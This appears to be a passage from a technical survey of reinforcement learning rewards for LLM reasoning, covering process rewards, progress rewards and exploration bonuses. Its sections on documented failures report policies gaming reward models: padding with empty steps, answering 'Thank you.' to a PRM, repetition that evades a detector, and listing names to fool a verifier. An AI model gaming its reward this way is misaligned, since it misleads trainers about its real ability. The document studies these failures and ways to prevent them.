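A reward can also credit sound steps in a response that ends with the wrong answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this approach in *Rewarding Progress*. At the time, PRMs with automatic labels improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome-level reward models. Setlur and colleagues argued that these PRMs were measuring the wrong thing.

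Those PRMs estimated the chance of success after each step, so a step's score also depended on the steps before it. A step that lowers the chance from 60% to 55% would score higher than one that raises it from 20% to 40%. Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded the change in that chance, which they called progress. The two steps would then earn −0.05 and +0.20.

The experiments measured progress with a separate policy, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. If the policy in training served as its own prover, the average update would be the same as with outcome rewards alone. The prover must also be neither too strong nor too weak. If a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 5% to 10%, a prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails, both before and after the step, would show little progress.

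| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy, best of 1 attempt | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Same policy, best of 4 attempts | 19% | 34% | 0.16 |
| Same policy, best of 100 attempts | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 0.006 |

A prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails can't distinguish helpful steps from useless ones. But Setlur and colleagues showed, in theory and experiments, that a prover somewhat weaker than the policy can still be useful.

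The training signal for a step is the policy's own chance of success after that step, plus α times the progress the step makes for the prover. It doesn't include progress from later steps. If it did, the progress terms would telescope to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That would only rescale the outcome reward and add a baseline, so the average update would keep the same direction.

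The reward has an effect because it counts only immediate progress, but this also means the shaping theorem doesn't apply to it. Training could favor a step that helps the prover but not the policy. Setlur and colleagues therefore require progress measured with the prover to correlate with the policy's own progress.

The connection to exploration is indirect. In the ticket example, the first two steps of the unusual rollout should make progress, so they would earn credit even though the answer was wrong. Crediting such steps keeps the model using more ways of starting a solution, without rewarding a step just because it is rare.

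Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict the prover's progress and used the predictions as rewards when training Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Training with these rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% compared with outcome rewards and required a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The trained policies also solved some hard problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with a very large number of samples. These comparisons are good evidence for step-level rewards, but none includes a bonus for unfamiliar steps.

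### From progress rewards to SHAPE

Later methods estimated progress directly from the policy's own answers and didn't need a trained reward model. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced MRT, which Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, used as a baseline. In their description, MRT stops at several points in a response, has the policy try to finish from each one, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential Φ. The advantage of the next segment is

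A = R + α · (R − Φ(s))

where R is the outcome reward and s is the state before the segment. This amounts to a larger outcome reward and a baseline, so on average it shouldn't change which behavior training favors. SHAPE replaces it with

A = R + α · (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

where s′ is the state after the segment. A segment now gets credit for the progress it makes. At each point, SHAPE samples several answers but allows the policy only about 16 tokens to finish. The potential therefore measures how well the policy does when it has to answer almost immediately, so in effect a hurried version of the policy serves as the prover.

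SHAPE also discourages long segments by lowering γ from close to 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for a long one. If a segment raises the potential from 0.25 to 0.75, the discounted difference is about 0.50 for a very short segment and 0.425 for a long one. SHAPE then gives more of a segment's credit to tokens where the policy had higher entropy, since these are more likely to be important decisions.

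Ai and colleagues prove that every correct response earns more than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. They don't claim that the best policies stay the same, because γ varies. They used an α of 0.3, so a wrong response earns at most 0.3 in total and a correct one at least 0.7. Like the TRM's formula, this keeps rewards for correct answers above those for wrong ones without requiring a final potential of zero.

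The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the average number of tokens per response in parentheses.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

SHAPE was more accurate than GRPO while using 23% to 32% fewer tokens. MRT also shortened responses, but on two of the three models it was no more accurate than GRPO, as one would expect if its potential function acts mainly as a baseline.

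The comparison with GRPO changes several things at once, including the potentials, the length penalty and the entropy weights. The best test of the potentials varied the number of segments per response. Going from one segment to eight substantially improved accuracy and increased the computing resources needed for training by about 17%, while 16 or 24 segments gave little further benefit. Dividing responses at fixed places instead of at high-entropy tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 0.3 points.

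The length penalty needed careful tuning. When Ai and colleagues let γ fall to 0.7, performance collapsed. At that setting, a long segment that reaches a potential of 1 contributes 0.70, less than a short segment that stops at 0.75. This rewards the policy for stopping before it reaches the answer.

The entropy weights are the part of SHAPE closest to an exploration bonus, and removing them lowered accuracy. They change how strongly training reinforces or penalizes a token, but they don't reward the policy for trying something unfamiliar.

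### Why the difference matters: a test with tools

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compared a difference with a sum. They trained models to answer questions about images by writing code, for example to zoom in on a detail. During training, the model gives an answer just before it uses this tool and again after it has considered the result. Each correct answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

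| Effect of the tool | Score before | Score after | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong answer | −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Leaves a right answer unchanged | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Leaves a wrong answer unchanged | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Makes a right answer wrong | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The difference rewards a tool call for what it changed, whereas the sum gives its highest reward when the tool wasn't needed. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the version using the difference averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, and the version using the sum averaged 67.5%. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is strong evidence for rewarding the change instead of the level, at least when each response has a clear before and after to compare.

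TACO also includes a small incentive to explore. If the answer is wrong both before and after a tool call, the tokens for that call don't receive the usual penalty for a wrong answer, so the policy can try a tool on a hard question without learning to avoid it after a failure. This exemption is part of the rule that decides which tokens receive outcome credit. Removing the whole rule lowered the average to 70.0%, but the rule also covers helpful, unnecessary and misleading calls, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive to explore.

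### Keeping the signals separate

TACO standardizes the outcome rewards and the tool rewards separately, and gives the tool rewards a weight of 0.15. *GDPO* (2026) uses the same idea as a general method for training with several rewards. If the trainer adds the rewards before standardizing them, a correct answer with no bonus and a wrong answer with a bonus of 1 get the same total and therefore the same advantage. *BalCapRL* proves that this order makes the loss of information unavoidable.

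Standardizing separately also has a drawback, because it magnifies small differences in exploration bonuses. In the two ticket rollouts, the lucky one gets +1 for its outcome, −1 for its process rewards and −1 for its bonuses, while the unusual one gets the opposite. With equal weights, the totals are −1 for the lucky rollout and +1 for the unusual one, so the rollout with the wrong answer scores higher. This would happen even if its bonus were only 0.001 larger than the lucky one's. Giving the process rewards and bonuses a weight of 0.4 each changes the totals to +0.2 for the lucky rollout and −0.2 for the unusual one.

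PRIME, a 2025 method by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, also keeps the two signals apart, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. For outcome rewards of 1, 1 and 0, this gives +0.5, +0.5 and −1. If all the answers are wrong, small differences in the step rewards stay small, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge them.

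PRIME gets its step rewards without any step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls models of this kind implicit PRMs. The reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for a token is

β · log(π_reward(token) / π_reference(token))

where π_reward and π_reference are the probabilities that the reward model and a reference model give the token. The trainer adjusts the reward model so that these token rewards add up to a high total for correct responses and a low total for wrong ones. Suppose the reward model gives "28" a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 60%. The token then earns 0.41β. If the two models give "30" probabilities of 5% and 20%, it earns −1.39β.

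The verifier would mark the lucky rollout as correct, so that rollout alone would teach the reward model to favor its two errors. The reward model can learn that 4 × 7 = 30 is a bad step only from other rollouts, where it usually leads to wrong answers. This can work quite well. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained implicit PRMs on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and found that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

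PRIME updates its reward model as the policy changes, but it requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this restriction by training on pairs of attempts in which one is better than the other.

More precise credit assignment doesn't necessarily make a policy explore more. In the experiments on entropy collapse, PRIME followed the same curve between entropy and accuracy as methods with only outcome rewards, so it lost about as much variety as they did for the same gain in accuracy.

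### The missing comparison

Testing whether step-level rewards and exploration bonuses work well together would require training the same model in four ways: with outcome rewards alone, with step-level rewards added, with a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning added, and with both. None of the experiments in this section includes all four. The TRM, progress rewards and TACO's comparison provide fairly clear evidence about the effect of judging reasoning or steps. RLSP isolates the effect of its exploration reward only for response length, and LexiHorizon doesn't isolate the effect of its effort bonus at all.

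The results of separate experiments on step-level rewards and exploration bonuses can't simply be added together, because the two signals can interfere. A process reward model (PRM) is likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar steps, which are the ones an exploration bonus encourages.

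## Documented failures: reward hacking and bias

Reward hacking can occur with a process reward model even when no exploration bonus pushes the policy toward unfamiliar steps. In experiments from 2024, a policy learned to collect reward for steps like "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics, while its accuracy fell by more than half.

A reward can be biased even if the policy never exploits it. If a trainer adds up step scores, ten sound steps score twice as much as five, so the reward favors long solutions from the first batch. The bias leads to hacking once the policy starts adding steps to increase its reward. A designer can often find a bias with simple arithmetic before training begins, whereas hacking depends on what the policy discovers during training.

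### Padding with useless steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and added a process reward model's score for each step to the outcome reward. The model solved 24.9% of MATH problems before training and 30.6% after training on the outcome reward alone. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the data, and further passes made it worse.

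In one example, the policy was asked for the tenth term of a number sequence and wrote steps such as "Find known numbers", "Establish formula" and "Plug numbers into formula". The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but every positive score added to the total. The response's total reward was 146, while the reward for a correct answer was 5.

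The PRM's training labels help explain the high scores. Software marked a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. A step that does nothing passes this test as long as the question is still solvable, so the labels did little to train the PRM to score empty steps low.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so it only penalizes steps that score below the threshold. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's. It ignores the last step's score because the outcome reward already covers that step. Over a whole solution, the Delta rewards add up to the first step's score.

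Suppose a solution has five empty steps with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and the policy then adds three more with scores of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13.

| Rule | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both remedies stop the policy from gaining reward by adding more empty steps, though neither detects that the first five are empty. A fixed penalty per step doesn't reliably prevent this gain. If the penalty is 0.5, a useless step with a score of 0.98 still adds 0.48 to the reward. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both a length penalty and dividing by length could still give the padded version a higher score than the original.

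With Clip and Delta together, accuracy on MATH was 31.4%, less than a percentage point above training on outcomes alone. For this model, the remedies mostly just kept the PRM from lowering accuracy. An outcome reward model, which estimates whether the final answer is right, had no effect, presumably because the verifier already provided that information.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies still often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its own reward, designed for a single problem, subtracts 0.3 when a response goes in circles without reaching the exact answer, and gives the exact answer full credit regardless of the step scores. Liu and colleagues cite studies that found both padded solutions and solutions with extremely few steps.

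### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the main cause of PRM hacking is adding scores together. When people use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step. PURE, the paper's training method, does the same. It gives the worst step's score to every step up to and including that one, and zero to the steps after it.

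The table applies both rules to the scores from one of their training examples. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with some mistakes.

| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | Minimum rule | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
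| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

The PRM reasonably gives negative scores to the wrong steps, but the sum rule still makes all three planning steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two with positive scores. A policy trained this way learns to plan and never solve. With the minimum rule, planning steps earn no reward unless the rest of the solution is sound. Adding a step also can't raise the minimum, and the padding in the solution above lowers it from 0.93 to 0.12.

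PURE uses the softened version in the last column. It weights each score r in proportion to exp(−r/T), so that low scores count most, and then adds up the results as usual. The table uses T = 1, but the training runs used T = 0.1, which comes much closer to the strict minimum.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both the sum rule and the minimum rule for combining scores. With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum rule and no verifier, the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from outcome rewards alone. This is strong evidence that the combining rule can matter as much as the scores themselves.

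### Failures that the minimum rule doesn't prevent

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't stop it. Around training step 270, the PRM's scores kept rising while the verifier's fell sharply. The researchers recorded the verifier's scores but didn't use them for training. The policy had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. The minimum rule favors writing fewer steps, whereas a sum favors writing more, because a single harmless sentence contains no bad step to lower the minimum.

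Using the verifier on 800 of the 8,000 training questions prevented this. It also raised the best average to 53.3%, though nearly all of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23. For the other two models, the gains were more evenly spread across benchmarks.

Another failure came from a biased baseline. The trainer subtracted the average step score of the other responses from the score of every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each total 0.6, a solution with two steps keeps 0.4, while one with eight steps ends up at −0.2. The policy learned to put its whole response into one long step, which defeats the purpose of a PRM. Subtracting a per-token baseline, calculated with the maximum response length, removed the bias.

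A third failure also got past the verifier. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, some long, highly repetitive responses ended in the right answer and earned full outcome credit. They first appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The researchers tried giving such responses no outcome reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

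### Nonsense that counts as novel

An exploration bonus has a different weakness, which is that it can reward incoherent text, because most measures of novelty score such text highly. A policy can produce new incoherent text without limit, so the bonus never runs out as it would for an agent that has visited every room in a maze.

A policy that earns an RND bonus for any response can raise its reward by generating what Punjwani and Goldblum call "novel garbage", so they give the bonus only to correct answers. MERCI addresses the same problem with a filter for irrelevant text.

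Requiring a correct answer excludes most nonsense, but a response can contain odd text and still reach the right answer. Adding a novelty bonus directly to DAPO made wording and answers more varied, but accuracy in mathematics fell slightly. The bonus may have rewarded variety that had little to do with solving problems.

### Paraphrase and the appearance of variety

Coherent text can also earn a bonus without containing a new idea. "Three adults cost 36 dollars" and "the price for the adults comes to $36" share few words but express the same step. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well common measures of variety distinguish different approaches from different wording.

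In one study, people judged whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, and their answers were compared with measures based on word sequences and embeddings. Both measures can be misleading even if no policy exploits them. Different approaches look alike because solutions to the same problem repeat material such as the given conditions. In a typical problem, about 61% of the words overlapped. Small changes in wording or notation were also enough to make solutions with the same approach look further apart than solutions with different ones.

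Next, they trained models with DIVER, which rewards either varied text or varied equations. A language model counted the different approaches in 16 correct solutions to each problem. It had agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions | Accuracy with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 15.2% |
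| GRPO | 1.79 | 27.8% |
| DIVER, varied text | 1.52 | 28.2% |
| DIVER, varied equations | 1.88 | 29.3% |

The text bonus left the policy with fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. Between steps 25 and 100 the measured variety of the text rose, but 80.6% of the increase came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. The equation bonus did slightly better than GRPO on this model and worse on a larger one.

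DIVER may still have improved reasoning, since accuracy rose a little. Hu and colleagues also had a language model compare solutions for completeness, consistency, relevance and efficiency, and it ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. They take this as evidence that the bonus changes more than the surface features of solutions. But solutions can get better without becoming more varied, so both findings can be true. If the range of approaches did narrow, the improvement must have come from something else.

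Some other measures seem harder to game. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports a test in which a language model reworded 300 solutions without changing their reasoning. The embeddings of the original and reworded versions had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for different solutions to the same question. If novelty is 1 minus similarity, a rewording would score 0.17, still about half the 0.32 that a different solution would score.

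*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward that counts how often the model marks a change in its reasoning. The model could insert these markers without changing its reasoning, but 83% of sampled markers accompanied a real shift. This suggests that rewarding a simple count doesn't always lead to widespread hacking.

### When the policy learns what the judge prefers

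One way to encourage exploration is to have a language model judge whether solutions take different approaches, and to reward the policy when they do. Lee and colleagues used a Qwen judge to group correct solutions by approach, and gave larger rewards to solutions in smaller groups. To check for reward hacking, they used GPT-5.2 as a second judge that played no part in training.

With one version of the reward, the Qwen judge that awarded it counted 1.79 approaches after training, compared with 1.70 after plain GRPO. GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches than after GRPO, 1.50 compared with 1.79. With a simpler version of the reward, variety fell during training by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2.

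This is clearer evidence of hacking than the results with DIVER's text bonus, because the two judges agreed that GRPO reduced variety but disagreed about the effect of the new reward. So a judge can be accurate enough to evaluate a policy but not to train it. Lee and colleagues tested only one model size, and a larger judge or policy might behave differently.

### Longer responses and repeated rewards

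Response length can cause both bias and reward hacking. If each token earns a bonus of 0.001, a response of 400 tokens earns 0.4 and one of 1,600 tokens earns 1.6, which is more than a correct answer earns. Averaging the bonus over the tokens removes this bias but creates another, because a short burst of strange text has a higher average than a long solution with one new idea. IMAGINE avoids the per-token sum by scoring each response once.

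Agents trained on tasks other than language have the same problem. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for agents in grid worlds. One of the most common failures was reward flooding, where small bonuses add up so much that the agent has little reason to finish the task. A bonus that the agent can earn only once, such as one for picking up a key, doesn't accumulate this way.

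They flagged possible flooding when the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent completed fewer than 20% of its tasks. A trainer with a verifier can run a similar check by plotting total reward and accuracy separately. If total reward rises while accuracy falls, as in the run that ended in "Happy Birthday", the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

### Why novelty and learned rewards work against each other

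A bonus for unfamiliar reasoning and a process reward model (PRM) can make each other's failures worse. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), training gradually moves the policy away from the text the reward model was trained on. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and even small changes in wording can change its scores substantially.

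Suppose the PRM's scores are off by at most 0.05 on familiar steps but by up to 0.5 on unfamiliar ones, and are too high as often as too low. These errors average zero, but training reinforces steps whose scores are too high and discourages those whose scores are too low, so the policy drifts toward whatever the PRM overrates. An exploration bonus speeds this up by supplying more unfamiliar steps.

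*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the curiosity signal as a warning rather than a bonus. It studies best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. Increasing N can improve the chosen response, but it also gives the reward model more chances to pick one that it overrates. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 responses.

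Their method, called caution, trains a predictor on typical responses, as RND does. It then subtracts the prediction error from the reward instead of adding it:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ · prediction error

If λ is 1, a strange response with a score of 2.0 and an error of 1.5 ends up at 0.5, while an ordinary one with a score of 1.6 and an error of 0.2 ends up at 1.4 and is chosen. The table gives accuracy with 512 responses. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar questions.

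| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical response worked best. Yu and colleagues also found that the predictor's target affects accuracy. Standard RND, which uses a random network as the target, raised final accuracy on GSM8K from 71.2% to at most 74.9%. Using the reward model's internal features as the target raised it to 81.0%, presumably because those features are more closely related to the reward model's scoring errors.

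These experiments select among finished responses and don't update a policy, so they support the explanation of the clash but don't show it happening in training. They suggest that whether to reward or penalize novelty depends on how answers are checked. Rewarding novelty is less risky with a verifier, which is equally reliable on familiar and unfamiliar solutions, than with a learned reward, whose scores are more doubtful when a response is novel.

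A trainer can't get both benefits by adding a bonus and subtracting a penalty based on the same prediction error, because the two partly cancel. It might work better to give the bonus only when the verifier marks the answer correct, and to reduce the PRM's influence on unfamiliar steps, but these experiments don't test that design.

### Right answers reached by shortcuts

Outcome rewards avoid many of these problems, but policies can game them too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfies a verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right label.

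To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and applied the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They then trained two identical models, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renames the trains. The model trained with the original verifier increasingly passed the original check while failing the renamed one. The other model showed almost no gap between the two checks. This is direct evidence that training on outcomes can cause hacking and that a stricter verifier can prevent it, at least on this type of task.

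Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for subtler shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry, such as guessing a formula from memory, extending a pattern from a few cases, and trying numbers until one fits. In their data, 2.2% of solutions to easy problems used such a shortcut, compared with 28.3% for olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct used shortcuts.

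The exact rates are uncertain. Three language models voted on whether each solution was a shortcut, and the result matched the judgment of human experts about 75% of the time. The models missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. This is reasonable overall but less certain for models that rarely take shortcuts, because false alarms could outnumber misses.

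Some shortcuts may not be failures. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number, so it estimated their size and searched nearby. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so any six primes with the right product must be the correct answer. Checking a guessed formula against one case is much weaker, because another formula might also fit that case.

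The study shows that rewarding the final answer would reinforce many solutions with no valid derivation. When a prompt told three of the strongest models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The study doesn't show that outcome training causes these shortcuts, because it compares finished models. GPT-4.1, the least accurate model, used them most, and newer GPT and Gemini models used them less than their predecessors.

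### Failures that each reward adds or removes

Ren and colleagues point out that a PRM, which checks individual steps, may miss a shortcut because each step can be valid, as when a model correctly tests one number after another. A novelty bonus doesn't help either, and could even favor an unusual guess.

| Reward | Failures it can reduce | Failures it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Empty responses, planning without solving | Shortcuts, lucky errors, loss of variety |
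| Sum of step scores | Credit for visibly wrong steps | Padding, planning without solving |
| Lowest step score | Padding, credit for visibly wrong steps | Very short or empty responses |
| Bonus for every response | Loss of variety | Nonsense, excessive length |
| Bonus for correct responses only | Loss of variety | Paraphrase, unnecessary oddity |

Each safeguard addresses a specific failure. Capping a bonus or adding it after standardizing can prevent it from reversing the sign of an advantage, and masking the final answer stops the policy from getting a bonus by changing only the last number. None of these helps the trainer distinguish a new idea from a paraphrase.

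## Matched comparisons: does a bonus beat ordinary outcome training?

An exploration bonus is worth adding only if it beats outcome-only training with the same compute. In a direct test published in October 2026, Punjwani and Goldblum trained three small models with DAPO for 300 steps, then repeated the training with an RND bonus for correct answers. The bonus made the models slightly less accurate.

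### A bonus added directly to DAPO

The reward for each response was

reward = correctness + λ · novelty + length penalty

Correct answers score +1 and wrong answers score −1, and only correct answers receive the novelty term. The length penalty subtracts up to 1 from responses that come close to the 32,768-token limit. The total reward is therefore at least 0 for a correct answer and at most −1 for a wrong one, however large λ is. The main runs used λ = 0.5.

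Adding the bonus to DAPO lowered average pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks from 45.6% to 45.1% on Qwen3-1.7B, from 62.6% to 62.2% on Qwen3-4B, and from 29.6% to 29.2% on Ministral-3-3B. Pass@64 also fell, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. In a further test with bonus weights from 0.25 to 2 and three random seeds, average accuracy was again lower than with DAPO alone.

These differences are small. Three of the five benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so if a model went from always solving one AIME problem to solving it one time in six, its average would fall by about 0.55 points. The results are good evidence that this bonus didn't help, but weaker evidence that it harmed mathematical reasoning.

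The bonus made the model's answers more varied. Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 9.4 distinct answers to each AIME 2024 problem with the bonus, compared with 8.5 after plain DAPO. But in these runs, plain DAPO caused little of the collapse in variety that the bonus is meant to prevent. With plain DAPO, entropy rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25, and pass@64 was higher than before training.

### Losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure

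Punjwani and Goldblum also tested general knowledge, logical reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. With the direct bonus, the models did worse on these tests than before training, even though they had improved at mathematics.

A verifier for mathematics checks only a small part of what a language model can do. If an update makes the model worse at chemistry or at following formatting instructions, the reward for solving equations stays the same, so training doesn't correct the damage. A novelty bonus makes such damage more likely because it pushes the model away from its usual behavior. The declines were modest. Punjwani and Goldblum suspect they would be much larger in longer training runs, but didn't test this.

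These runs didn't include a penalty for drifting from the original model. Such a penalty might limit the damage, but it can also prevent learning. When Gao and colleagues added one to plain GRPO with a weight of 0.01, accuracy on the Countdown-4 puzzle fell from 38.7% to 17.8%. They evaluated IMAGINE only on mathematics and number puzzles, so their results don't show whether it damaged other abilities.

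### Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum's alternative, Exploration-Distillation, uses separate copies of the model for exploring and for learning:

1. An explorer trains for 200 steps with DAPO and the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's responses that are correct, finish within a token limit and don't repeat themselves in a loop. It then selects the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
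3. A student, which starts from the original model, learns to imitate these solutions. This step is called distillation.
4. The student trains for 100 steps with DAPO and no bonus.

The student never receives a novelty reward, and its weights never mix with the explorer's. In the multi-round version, each student becomes the starting point for the next explorers and student. Several explorers can train in parallel. λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. The total is still 300 reinforcement learning steps, divided among the explorers and students.

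| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4% | 73.8% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 28.0% | 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 81.1% | 29.6% | 60.1% |
| DAPO with direct bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 80.8% | 29.2% | 59.2% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 82.8% | 30.9% | 62.4% |
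| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% | 64.7% | 84.5% | 32.2% | 64.6% |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% | 66.5% | 87.6% | 34.8% | 72.6% |

One round of Exploration-Distillation did better than DAPO with four times as many steps, and several rounds did better still. More than half of the one-round gain on Qwen3-1.7B came from one benchmark, AIME 2026, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 46.3%. But the advantage appeared on all three models and was largest for pass@64 with several rounds, so there is fairly strong evidence that the whole procedure beats DAPO. Exploration-Distillation also avoided the loss of general ability.

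### How much of the gain comes from the bonus

Punjwani and Goldblum also tried two other novelty measures in the one-round version on Qwen3-1.7B. One was the average distance to the 16 most similar of the last 4,096 correct responses, and the other was an elliptical bonus like RepExp's. Average accuracy was 47.4% with the first and 48.1% with the second, compared with 48.9% with RND and 45.6% with plain DAPO, so the procedure doesn't depend on a particular bonus. They tested these two measures only inside Exploration-Distillation, so the results don't show how well either would work as a direct bonus.

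They also removed individual stages and measured accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 50.1% |
| Distillation without filtering, then DAPO | 49.8% |
| Distillation with filtering, without DAPO afterwards | 49.8% |
| Full procedure | 52.8% |

Filtering and the final stage of DAPO both seem necessary, although this test covers only 30 problems. Choosing the shortest solution mattered less. With three explorers, it raised the average over five benchmarks from 48.95% to 49.47%.

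The tables don't include a run of the full procedure with λ set to zero. Training a model on its own filtered solutions is an established method that can improve reasoning without a novelty bonus, so filtering and distillation might account for much of the gain. The student's learning rate was also one-fifth of the DAPO baseline's, which could have helped.

This control is especially important for the version with several rounds. Gains leveled off after four rounds, and with three explorers and four rounds, each explorer trained for only 16 or 17 steps per round. Its RND predictor started from scratch every round and received one update per step, so it had little time to learn which responses were familiar.

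Indirect evidence suggests that the bonus helps. The student's accuracy was highest when λ was around 0.5, and a decreasing λ worked better than a constant one. But the bonus can be too strong, even when the explorer and student are separate models. At λ = 2, the explorer produced 23.6 distinct answers per AIME 2024 problem, but the student produced only 7.9, fewer than the 8.9 that the model produced before training.

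The bonus also tended to make the explorers' reasoning less faithful, meaning that the reasoning supported their final answers less well. This effect was mild by the last round, and the students largely avoided it. The filter checks answers, length and repetition but not whether the reasoning supports the answer, so some poorly supported solutions could still reach the students.

### Why other experiments found gains

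Researchers report better accuracy in most experiments with direct bonuses, but these experiments differ from the October test in several ways. The last column of this table shows the change in pass@1, in percentage points, when researchers added the bonus to the baseline.

| Bonus | Starting model | Baseline | Answers that can earn it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RND bonus | Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | Correct | −0.6 |
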